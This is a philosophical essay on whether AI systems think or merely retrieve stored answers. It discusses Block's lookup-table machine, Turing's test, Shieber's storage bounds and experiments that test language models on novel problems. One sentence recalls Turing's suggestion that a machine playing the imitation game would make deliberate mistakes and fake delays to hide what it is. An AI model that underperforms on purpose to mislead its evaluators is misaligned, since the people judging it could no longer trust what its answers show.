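# Mimicry and Genuine Thinking in Machines

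## The question: right answers and how they are produced

Machines now hold conversations, do well in professional examinations and write computer programs. People disagree about whether any of them thinks, and much of the disagreement is about how they produce their answers. A machine can give a right answer by retrieving one it has stored, or by working it out using internal states that represent the things in question. An observer who sees only the answers may be unable to tell which it did. Many philosophers hold that this difference matters to whether the machine thinks. Others hold that a machine thinks if its behaviour is good enough, regardless of how it produces that behaviour.

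The suspicious case is usually called mimicry, which means producing the outward signs of thinking because a designer or training process copied or selected for those signs, whether or not thinking lies behind them. An actor playing a surgeon does think, but is still a mimic in this sense because the lines about arteries come from a script.

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses "intelligence" to mean something like the possession of thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. By this definition, a slow pupil who understands fractions is intelligent, but a pocket calculator may have no intelligence at all, even though it calculates faster than any mathematician.

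### A table and a procedure

Addition of two whole numbers, for example, is a function, which means it pairs inputs with outputs. It pairs 3 and 4 with 7, and 25 and 17 with 42. The function determines which answer is right, but not how to find it. A step-by-step procedure for finding the answer is called an algorithm, and there are usually many algorithms for the same function.

The neuroscientist David Marr illustrated this distinction with a supermarket cash register in his 1982 book on vision. The register computes addition, and the theory of addition consists of facts that hold in any notation, such as that the order of the two numbers makes no difference and that adding zero changes nothing. How the register adds is a separate question, which depends on the choice of notation and algorithm. How a physical device carries out that algorithm is a third question. A child who adds on paper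 from right to left, carrying where necessary, may use the same algorithm that the register carries out with wires and transistors.

The crudest way for a machine to add is with a lookup table, a stored list of inputs paired with outputs. The machine retrieves the answer without working it out. For two numbers from 0 to 99, the table has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. For two n-digit numbers (counting 00042 as a five-digit number), it has 10^n × 10^n = 10^(2n) entries, so adding a digit to both numbers makes the table a hundred times longer.

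The carrying procedure taught at school needs far less. In each column it takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and returns a digit to write down and a carry to pass to the left. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 facts, and the same 200 serve every column. To add 34957 and 70764, we start on the right, where 7 and 4 make 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. Next, 5, 6 and the carried 1 make 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 9, 7 and 1 make 17, so we write 7 and carry 1. Then 4, 0 and 1 make 5, with nothing to carry, and 3 and 7 make 10. The sum is 105721.

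| Digits in each number | Entries in a full table | Facts for carrying | Columns to work through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 200 | 5 |
| 20 | 10^40 | 200 | 20 |

An addition table that stops at 99 has no entry for 100 + 5, while the carrying procedure works for numbers of any length, given enough paper.

The procedure also contains a small table, since the 200 facts are a stored list and most adults recall that 7 and 4 make 11. The difference between retrieving and computing therefore depends on whether the stored items are answers to whole questions or reusable steps that a procedure combines. A machine could fall in between by storing the sums of all pairs of two-digit blocks, with and without a carry (20,000 facts), and carrying only from block to block. It would retrieve more and compute less than the schoolchild does.

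An engineer can instead shrink the stored part almost to nothing. Block's later textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes an adder for single binary digits made of two gates, small circuits with two inputs and one output. One gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, which gives the right-hand digit of the sum. The other outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which gives the carry. Block holds that for components as simple as gates, only what they do matters to a computational account, so two gates that give the same outputs for the same inputs are equivalent, even if one is electrical and the other hydraulic. He says this is not true of larger devices. Two multipliers may both take and return decimal numbers and always give the same answers, yet one converts the numbers to binary, multiplies them and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout.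 They compute the same function by different algorithms, and their answers alone can't show which multiplier uses which algorithm.

### Symbols and what they stand for

An adder handles numerals, which are easy to confuse with the numbers people care about. The numeral "10" denotes ten in decimal notation and two in binary, and the Roman "II" also denotes two. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them; semantics is what they mean. Block describes the binary adder in both ways. Syntactically, the numerals "1" and "1" lead to the numeral "10", and semantically, one and one lead to two. The adder responds only to the form of symbols, but it can add because its designer arranged the circuit so that the syntactic pattern always mirrors the semantic one.

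The choice of symbols affects which algorithms are practical. Carrying works column by column because decimal notation gives each power of ten its own place. Roman numerals, such as XXXVII for thirty-seven, have no such columns, and Marr points out that they are hard to multiply.

Philosophers use a second pair of terms, vehicle and content, for anything that stands for something else, including symbols. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, explains them with an adder. One mapping goes from the machine's physical states (voltages, say) to numerals, and another goes from the numerals to numbers. The states that stand for 2 and 3 cause the machine to enter the state that stands for 5.

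Roughly, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. The encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for or are about other things, often things outside the system. Representations can also be wrong about those things, as when someone takes a white wall to be red. Similarly, if a column in an adder comes to 12 but the part that holds the carry stays at 0, that part misrepresents the sum so far. Philosophers have proposed stricter, formal criteria for when a state counts as a representation.

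The full table of sums has no state for the carry, because it never processes part of a sum. Its entries stand for numbers only through the people who write and read them, as printed words stand for things. Block calls this kind of content "derived", and calls the content that a system's states have for the system itself "original".

### Neural networks and language models

Engineers who build an adder from gates know its algorithm because they chose it, but they choose much less of how a neural network works. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes such networks as systems that learn a task from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. A network consists of many simple units in successive layers, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds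 up the results, applies a simple mathematical function to the total and passes the outcome to the next layer. The numbers that a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

Training sets the network's weights. A formula called the loss function measures how badly the network does on an example, and an optimisation program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. After millions or billions of examples, the network performs the task well, although no one has written down the steps it should follow.

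A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it:

P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_(i−1))

A language model should give the token "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". To write a longer text, the model adds a likely token to the end and repeats the process with the lengthened text. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token starts as a list of numbers and every layer updates that list with information from other tokens. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The makers of a chatbot first train the model on text, often trillions of words, and then on sample conversations and answers that people have ranked.

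Suppose such a model receives "36 + 48 =" and outputs "84". Training rewards the right token however the model produces it. The model may have memorised the sum from its training text, meaning that its weights store that example well enough to reproduce it. Or it may have learned a procedure that yields 84, which could resemble carrying or be unlike any method taught in school.

Two quick answers to this puzzle fail. The first is that a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". It treats the original training objective as a full account of what the model does, and it overlooks later training, which has other aims. The second answer is that the model is a gigantic lookup table. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite studies in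 which models produce text absent from their training data, and evidence that their capacity to memorise is limited. A few trillion words also cannot contain all 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers, so a model that reliably added such numbers without a calculator could not be retrieving whole sums. None of this shows how much of a model's ordinary success comes from memory.

### Judging by conversation

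In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by what they say. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions them both and tries to work out from their typewritten replies which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Because the players are hidden and their replies are typewritten, the interrogator can judge only the content of the answers, not looks or voice.

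Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questions. According to Millière and Buckner, language models now reliably pass short controlled tests of this kind. They trace the idea back to Descartes, who could imagine a machine that utters words but not one that gives a meaningful answer to whatever anyone says to it.

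Turing saw that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the imitation game for that reason. This did not trouble him much, because the objection would not apply to a machine that played well. His proposal is therefore best read as offering a sufficient but not necessary sign of thinking.

The opposing view is that the inner process matters. Turing quotes a version of it from a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". By this standard, the same sonnet with a different cause would not be enough. Turing replied that nobody has direct access to other people's thoughts either, and that examiners already use conversation to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".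 He imagined examining a sonnet-writing machine this way. When asked whether "a winter's day" would work as well as "a summer's day", the machine answers that nobody wants that comparison. When reminded that Christmas is a winter's day, it explains that the phrase means a typical one.

Jefferson asked for feeling as well as thought. Block defends a view, which he calls psychologism, that does not require feeling. It holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to everything anyone might ever put to them, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all. His main argument uses an imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored conversations.

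The sample dialogue in Turing's paper shows how hard it can be to tell from an answer how it was produced. Told to add 34957 to 70764, the player pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and forgetting the carry into the hundreds column would produce this error, which suggests that the player added column by column. Errors are often good evidence of the method used because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. But Turing says later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid being identified by its accuracy. Such a machine could find the exact sum at once, change one digit and wait half a minute.

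### Three questions

Disputes about whether a machine thinks or only mimics thinking run together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Does the machine retrieve its answer or compute it?
2. If it computes the answer, does the computation run on states that have content?
3. If it does, is that thinking?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats the choice between table look-up and processing based on representations as a question about which algorithm a language model runs. That seems right, and it means the question can be investigated without first settling what "thinking" means. But showing that a model does not look its answers up would not by itself show that it represents anything, because some tasks need neither. Martínez mentions a person running to catch a ball. The runner might compute where it will land, or might just move so that the ball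 appears to travel at a constant speed. The second method brings the runner to the right place without a stored answer or an internal state that stands for the landing point. A network could in principle get its results in a comparable way, so the claim that it uses representations needs separate evidence.

Evidence that a language model's representations have content would not settle whether it thinks, and Yetman deliberately takes no position on whether those representations amount to thoughts. Block notes that some philosophers assign content to a tree's rings because they represent its age, but none of them calls the rings intelligent. A cash register carries digits when it adds, and its states stand for numbers, at least to the people who built it, yet hardly anyone would say it thinks or reasons. By Turing's standard it gives no sign of thinking, because it cannot hold a conversation.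 But someone who judges thinking by the inner process has to say what more that process would need. Block suggests a certain "richness", which may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he would like to be able to say more about what it is.

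## A lookup table that passes every test of conversation

Block argues for psychologism by describing a machine that converses as well as a person but, in his view, has no intelligence. The machine is a counterexample to behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or being ready to behave, in certain ways. He first repairs the behaviourist's definition of intelligence so that nobody can blame the result on careless wording.

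### From passing a test to having a capacity

The crudest definition counts a machine as intelligent if it passes Turing's test. This relies on the judges, who may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, and who can be fooled by simple programs. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. If it found no key word, it gave a stock reply such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

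Block's improved definition leaves the judges out. He doubts that anyone could say what makes a reply "sensible" without already appealing to intelligence, but he assumes for the sake of argument that it can be done. He also replaces a disposition with a capacity. Something has the disposition to answer sensibly if it would do so when questioned, while it has the capacity if it would do so given further internal conditions, such as working speech organs or a willingness to cooperate. A paralysed person and a clever person who prefers to play the fool both lack the disposition but have the capacity. The result, which Block calls the neo-Turing Test conception, identifies conversational intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

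This version escapes the standard objections to behaviourism. One is that a perfect actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any, so pain behaviour is not enough for pain. A parallel case for intelligence looks impossible, because faking intelligent replies to any question at all would seem to require intelligence. Block offers his machine as an example of something that fakes such replies without being intelligent.

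### The machine

A typist could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. In this thought experiment, a large team of programmers goes through them all and records on tape those that read as a conversation in which at least one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

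A second version stores a tree instead of a list. The programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening remark, then one to each thing the judge could say next, and so on down every branch. They do not have to foresee clever questions. Block explained in a 2010 online comment that they write a reply to every sequence of letters and spaces a judge could type in the remaining time, and that some of those sequences will happen to describe a laser or another device the programmers had never thought of.

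The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Judges would recognize a machine that took the same time over both, so each reply needs a stored pattern of delays. The judges also must not compare their conversations, because they might notice that the same table governs all of them.

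The machine is built to reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it qualifies as intelligent under the neo-Turing Test conception. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Block concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and that psychologism is therefore true.

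A two-way radio also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end, but it has no capacity of its own to reply, because that person must hear each question. The table has that capacity, because no signal from the judge reaches the programmers.

Block extends the argument beyond typing. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Each picture has a fixed number of dots, so only finitely many sequences of pictures are possible in any given period. Programmers could in principle list them all and store a suitable movement for each. The resulting robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation by looking up what to do.

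### Echoes and Martians

Block considers the objection that every programmed machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. He replies that engineers who build an intelligent machine will presumably give it general ways of learning and solving problems. Its answers will then be its own, just as a child's intelligence is its own even though its parents did much to produce it.

Another objection is that Block has just given "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about what happens inside. Block answers with a story about chess. Jones plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's moves in his game against the second, and the second's replies in his game against the first. His play is brilliant on both boards, but the grandmasters are in effect playing each other, and Jones found the trick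 in a comic book. Anyone who learns this stops treating his games as evidence of genius. The ordinary concept of intelligence therefore already allows for performances that mislead because they echo someone else's intelligence.

However, echoing is not the main reason for Block's verdict. In a footnote, he imagines a cosmic accident producing the same machine, with no programmers for it to echo. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would be just as elementary.

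Judging intelligence by inner processes need not be a prejudice in favour of beings built like us. Suppose that people meet Martians who behave just as humans do, and the two species trade and humans enjoy Martian films. Psychologists then discover that the two species process information differently. One might reason directly with English sentences, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that displays their logical form. Block says that calling the Martians unintelligent on these grounds would be "crude human chauvinism". The Martians can still count as intelligent under psychologism, which holds that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour is not intelligent but leaves room for many different ways that are.

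Block does not have to say what all those ways have in common. If a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, one could reject it without having a better definition. But the argument then depends on the reader agreeing that the machine is stupid. According to McDermott, almost everyone who hears the argument does agree.

### Two challenges to the verdict

McDermott thinks people look at the lookup program, which is trivial, when they should compare the whole table with a person. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind, leaving aside what experience feels like. Automatic rules for rewriting programs could turn that program into a table that gives the same replies for an hour, without anyone having to think of the replies. McDermott calls this table an "optimized" version of the original program and argues that we should grant it whatever mental states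 we grant the original, although it has a shorter lifespan.

This is a good answer to the claim that all the machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, but a weaker one to Block's footnote, which does not depend on where the table came from. The answer also assumes that rewriting a program preserves its mental states if it preserves its replies, which psychologism denies. The same kind of rewriting could turn the carrying procedure into a full table of sums, which gives the same answers but has no state for the carry. If thinking depends on such intermediate states, rewriting could remove the thinking too.

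The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine is unintelligent but disagrees about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he holds that it is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing, and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

For this to work, the machine's behaviour must differ from an intelligent person's somewhere. Block stipulates that its replies during the hour are sensible, so the difference must lie elsewhere. One possible difference is that the machine has nothing to say after the hour is over. Block replies that people also run down, and few could keep up a conversation test for ninety years. The machine also knows nothing that happened after the programmers finished, but Block points out that a castaway like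 Robinson Crusoe is still intelligent despite knowing no recent news.

A behaviourist might reply that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, whereas the table would still run out. Block accepts that this is probably true under some idealisation. But he says that stating the idealisation requires distinguishing a language mechanism from the memory and motives that limit it, and that distinction is a theory of what goes on inside. Ben-Yami's position therefore seems to need a notion of behaviour that covers more than the replies but does not depend on the internal mechanism, and it is hard to find one that also explains why this machine is stupid.

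### The size of the table

The machine is also absurdly large. Block works from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, admittedly at random, that 10^15 of these make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the number of possible strings is

(10^15)^100 = 10^(15 × 100) = 10^1500,

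which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree saves a great deal. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences and the tree has one reply to each, only the judge's sentences multiply the branches, which gives (10^15)^50 = 10^750. That is still hopeless, and it leaves out nonsensical remarks, to which the machine must also reply.

Block answers that his machine need only be logically possible. The neo-Turing Test conception is meant to define intelligence, so a single coherent case of something with the capacity but without intelligence would refute it, just as one imaginable married bachelor would refute the definition of "bachelor".

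This reply works against anyone who offers a definition, but Turing's defenders don't need one. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks. McDermott says he can't see what difference this makes. It matters to someone deciding what to conclude from a real conversation. They can ignore a machine that is logically possible but couldn't actually exist, just as a detective can ignore a suspect who would have had to travel faster than light.

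A critic can also build the objection into the definition of intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed Block to consider an amended version that defines intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion. In an exponential explosion, each extra step in a task multiplies the resources needed, for example by ten. Block replies that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. He also sees a problem with each of two readings of the condition. If it means a machine must postpone the explosion long enough to get through the test, some compact version of his table might meet it. If it means a machine must avoid exponential methods altogether, people may fail it, since human thinking may also rely on methods that would explode if the task were long enough.

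Block adds that the amendment might not exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer could predict what you would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. For a longer conversation, it would only have to keep solving the same equations. Block thinks such a machine would not be intelligent, and suggests that the same may be true of one that simulates your psychology. This is less convincing than the table, because a full simulation of someone's psychology does not process information in an elementary way. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, reports that Block later said he had gone too far here.

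### Ruling out the table from outside

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that the table is logically possible, but argues that a judge can rule it out by conversation, given a modest assumption about physics. He bases the argument on interactive proofs, a procedure in computer science in which a verifier gives random challenges to someone who claims an ability, until the chance that they are succeeding by luck is negligible.

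Shieber begins with the step from a few conversations to a general capacity. Suppose that a machine could reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible series of remarks. Let the judge pick k series at random. The probability that the machine nevertheless does well on more than three-quarters of them is less than about

e^(−k/16).

With 100 series this is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 about 1 in 10^27. Good performance on a random sample is therefore very strong evidence of good performance on remarks nobody has tried.

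Each additional bit of text doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table that stores N bits can cover conversations of only about log2(N) bits. Shieber estimates the capacity of the universe by imagining one bit in each of the smallest regions that quantum theory allows. This gives 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. A table of that size could cover conversations of about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so this is about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in under a minute.

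The limit barely depends on the physical assumptions. If the universe held 10^1200 bits, the limit would rise to about 800 words, still less than five minutes of talk. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) recalculates the limit as 37 seconds, then lowers it to 27 to allow for the time a signal takes to cross a huge machine. A spherical machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre could sustain less than six seconds of conversation.

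Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case his tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, under current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter can be divided.

Shieber's argument also offers a way past the dilemma about exponential explosion. He compares the length of a conversation with the amount of storage, rather than asking whether the machine uses exponential methods. A machine with 10^15 bits of memory could cover only about 50 bits of conversation by exact lookup, or ten words. People talk sensibly for hours without anything like the memory a table would need, so they pass easily, while the table fails at any size. The condition does not seem ad hoc either, since a ban on exponential storage is a precise way of saying that the machine must not have memorised its replies. It is still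 a condition on what is inside the machine, as Block said, but Shieber argues that outward behaviour can show whether a machine meets it.

The calculation assumes that the judge samples evenly from all possible remarks, but real people ask many of the same questions, so a machine that stored replies to common ones could last far longer than these figures suggest. Shieber also claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have shown that every machine that passes is intelligent. Block seems right that sensible replies do not logically guarantee intelligence, and Shieber seems right that an exact table is not a serious explanation of a long conversation on unrestricted topics.

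### Retrieval that is not exact

Block himself mentions a machine that would combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Shieber's bound on complete tables does not rule out such hybrids, and many critics of language models have something like them in mind. Yetman quotes a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues that describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data. He notes that the phrase might just describe the task, since any language model combines words according to how they occur together in text. Or it might mean that the algorithm draws the model's output at random from a learned table, and only this reading makes the model a kind of lookup machine.

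Yetman considers two looser versions of the lookup table. Saba (2024) compares language models to fuzzy hash tables, which put inputs with shared features into the same "bucket" and give them similar outputs. Kambhampati (2024) describes the models as doing approximate retrieval. When an input is not in the table, these systems use the closest match.

Yetman's example is a program that translates English into French. It has stored "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*, and nobody has given it the word "kitty". An exact table would fail. The approximate translator breaks each word into pairs of neighbouring letters and finds the stored word that shares the most pairs. "Kitty" shares three with "kitten" and none with "cat", so the program answers *chaton*, which is a reasonable translation of a word it has never met. The same method gives these results for other words:

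| New word | Letter pairs | Shared with "cat" | Shared with "kitten" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitty | ki, it, tt, ty | 0 | 3 | *chaton* |
| tomcat | to, om, mc, ca, at | 2 | 0 | *chat* |
| kitchen | ki, it, tc, ch, he, en | 0 | 3 | *chaton* |

Yetman replies that approximate retrieval is one way in which processing based on representations might work, not an alternative to it. The program compares its input with stored patterns of letters, and he thinks we can plausibly regard those patterns as learned representations of the input's features. Similarly, a system that judges grammar might sort sentences by their resemblance to stored patterns of syntax.

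This is right, but it may not fully answer the critics' complaint. The translator's patterns represent letter pairs, not kittens, which is why the program translates "kitchen" as *chaton*. Someone who calls a language model a fuzzy table could accept that it represents features of text and still deny that it represents what the text is about. Yetman deliberately leaves that question open, so his reply answers the claim that such a model has no representations, but not the suspicion that it has the wrong ones.

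The reply may also prove too much, because Block's machine compares the judge's sentence with stored sentences too. If comparing an input with a stored pattern were enough for representation, even the exact table would represent sentences, and lookup would no longer differ from representation. Yetman can resist this because he requires more than a match. On his account, the information in a representation must help the system behave robustly, meaning that small changes in conditions do not upset it. An exact table fails when the judge adds a single letter and the resulting sentence is not on the list, while the fuzzy translator copes with some new spellings.

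But robustness comes in degrees, and Yetman accepts that it depends on the task and the environment. A translator that compares letter pairs is robust if it is given only variants of words it has stored, but it fails on a whole dictionary. Many cases lie between an exact table and a system that translates by meaning, just as many lie between retrieving a sum and computing it. It is therefore better to ask which features a model's stored patterns capture, and how far those features let it generalize beyond its examples, than to ask whether it uses lookup or representations.

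In another popular comparison, the writer Ted Chiang in 2023 called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of all the text on the web. A JPEG is a lossy compression of a picture. It saves space by discarding detail, then fills in something similar when someone opens the file. Chiang suggests that a language model does this with text, so its sentences look new because it has lost the exact wording, not because it has understood anything.

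Yetman agrees that language models compress text. Prediction and compression are closely related, because likely text can be given shorter codes. A token with probability p needs about −log2(p) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 needs one bit and a token with probability 1/1000 needs about ten. Training a model to predict text better therefore also makes it a better compressor. But Yetman sees no conflict between compression and representation, since compression may be how a model forms its representations.

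Whether compression is more than blurred storage depends on which regularities the compressor finds. One compressor might reduce a table of sums to the carrying procedure, which can add and reproduces every entry exactly. Another might save space by keeping only the rough size of each sum, so that 36 + 48 came out as "about 80", and the result could not add.

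## What tests of behaviour can and cannot show

A sum that neither of these compressors had stored would tell them apart, because the one that kept the carrying procedure would get it right and the one that kept only rough sizes would not. Most behavioural tests of language models rely on the same reasoning. A system that can only retrieve stored answers must fail when it hasn't stored the answer, so testers look for questions that a model cannot have encountered before and count how many it gets right.

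Long before computers, Descartes treated the human ability to reply appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances as evidence of reason, according to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

If a model correctly answers a question whose answer it cannot have stored, it did not retrieve that answer. But a failure does not show that the model depends on retrieval, because it may have tried to work the answer out and made a mistake.

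### Has the model seen the question?

A model's training text may include the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Exam papers are especially vulnerable because people post them online with solutions. Yetman cites evidence that larger models memorise more and that models are more likely to memorise text that appears often, so a famous question is a poor test.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports signs of contamination in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. People scored higher on the 2025 examination than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 examination was easier, but the models scored lower on it. One explanation is that the 2024 problems were already in the models' training text. The evidence is indirect, since human averages depend on who sits the examination, and a problem that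 is easy for people may be hard for a model.

Testing a model only on questions written after its training ended helps rule out copied answers, but it may not be enough, because a chatbot with a search engine could look up an answer published yesterday. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes between what a model's weights store, what the current conversation contains, and what outside sources the product can consult. Lin suggests checking whether a particular output appears in the training text, exactly or nearly so, rather than assuming that a model copies everything it writes.

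Suspicion of contamination can also become an excuse for ignoring every result. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro accepts that a particular complaint may be justified. He objects when critics apply it to every success, whether or not anyone has checked, because then no evidence could change their minds. People also learn from textbooks, and nobody says this means they can't understand. Gilestro asks sceptics to name in advance a feasible test that they would also accept as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

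### Rotated colours

Researchers can deal with contamination by altering a familiar problem so that the memorised answers become wrong while the relations between them stay the same. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, did this with colours. Computers store a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue, so pure red is (255, 0, 0). These numbers place each colour at a point in a cube, with similar colours close together.

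Patel and Pavlick gave language models the codes and names of some colours, mostly shades of red, and then asked them to name the codes of quite different colours, such as shades of blue. The examples were in the prompt, so the models' weights did not change. But the web has many tables of colour codes and names, which a model could have memorised.

Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the whole colour cube and repeated the test. For example, a quarter turn about a line through the middle of the cube, parallel to the blue axis, sends (r, g, b) to (255 − g, r, b). Red moves from (255, 0, 0) to (255, 255, 0), which is normally the code for yellow, and orange moves from (255, 165, 0) to (90, 255, 0). Every memorised code for these colours is now wrong, but red and orange are still 165 units apart. As a second control, they shuffled the colour names at random, which also destroyed the relations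 between the colours.

The largest model, GPT-3, had the right name among its three most likely answers for 34 per cent of the true codes, 36 per cent of the rotated codes and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. If it had relied on memorised codes, rotation should have lowered its score towards the shuffled one. The same happened with compass directions, with scores of 60, 61 and 9 per cent. Patel and Pavlick compare this to being lost in the woods. If someone points east and tells you it is north, you will conclude that west is south, because you know how the directions relate to one another.

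This is good evidence against retrieval of stored pairs, although GPT-3 still missed about two-thirds of the colours. Patel and Pavlick counted part of the right name as correct, so "red" would do for "deep tuscan red". Yetman mistakenly says that they required an exact match, and suggests that the scoring may therefore have been too strict. Patel and Pavlick report that exact matching lowers the scores but leaves the pattern intact. The pattern was much weaker in the smaller models. The largest of these, with 1.5 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, scored 19, 18 and 16 per cent on colours.

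### A sum disguised as a question

De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, changed the symbols of a problem instead. Each prompt defined new symbols for the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign, and then gave a sum written in them. In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8 and "France" for the plus sign, so the sum 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The right answer is 40896, in digits or in the new symbols, and the tempting wrong answer is Paris.

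They used the same five sums throughout and asked for each ten times at every level of difficulty. The levels differed only in how much the disguised sum meant when read as English. These are the percentages of correct sums:

| What the symbols spell out | GPT-4o | DeepSeek r1 | DeepSeek v3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Unconnected words | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
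| A statement | 82 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| A request for a long answer | 60 | 60 | 94 | 100 |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 40 | 88 | 94 |

The top row counts against exact lookup. All four models nearly always translated and added the sums correctly, although no table of past prompts would contain them in a notation invented for the test. The lower rows show that two of the models did not apply the dictionary as a purely formal rule. If they had, the ordinary meanings of the words would have made no difference to the sum. GPT-4o always attempted the sum and never answered the disguised question, but it got the sum wrong increasingly often.

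De Leeuw and colleagues' results do not support their general conclusion that language models have no genuine capacity for reasoning, only learned steps that resemble it. If a score of 40 per cent counts against reasoning, o1's 94 per cent on the same prompts should count in favour of it. The researchers did not test people, who might also make mistakes when the symbols for a sum spell out a question. They also admit that a phrase such as "answer in one word" may test something other than the handling of symbols, since a model could take it as an instruction. GPT-4o and DeepSeek r1 have identical scores at four of the five levels, which is surprising for models from different companies and a good reason to repeat the experiment.

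### Definitions and their use

Definitions are easy to memorise. A model could have read hundreds of explanations of what a haiku is, so a good definition is weak evidence that it can recognise or write one. Teachers accept definitions as evidence that pupils understand a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this works for people but may not for models.

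"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a question or two will expose the mistake. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S that catches every human misunderstanding. If a person's f agrees with f* on all of S, it agrees with f* everywhere.

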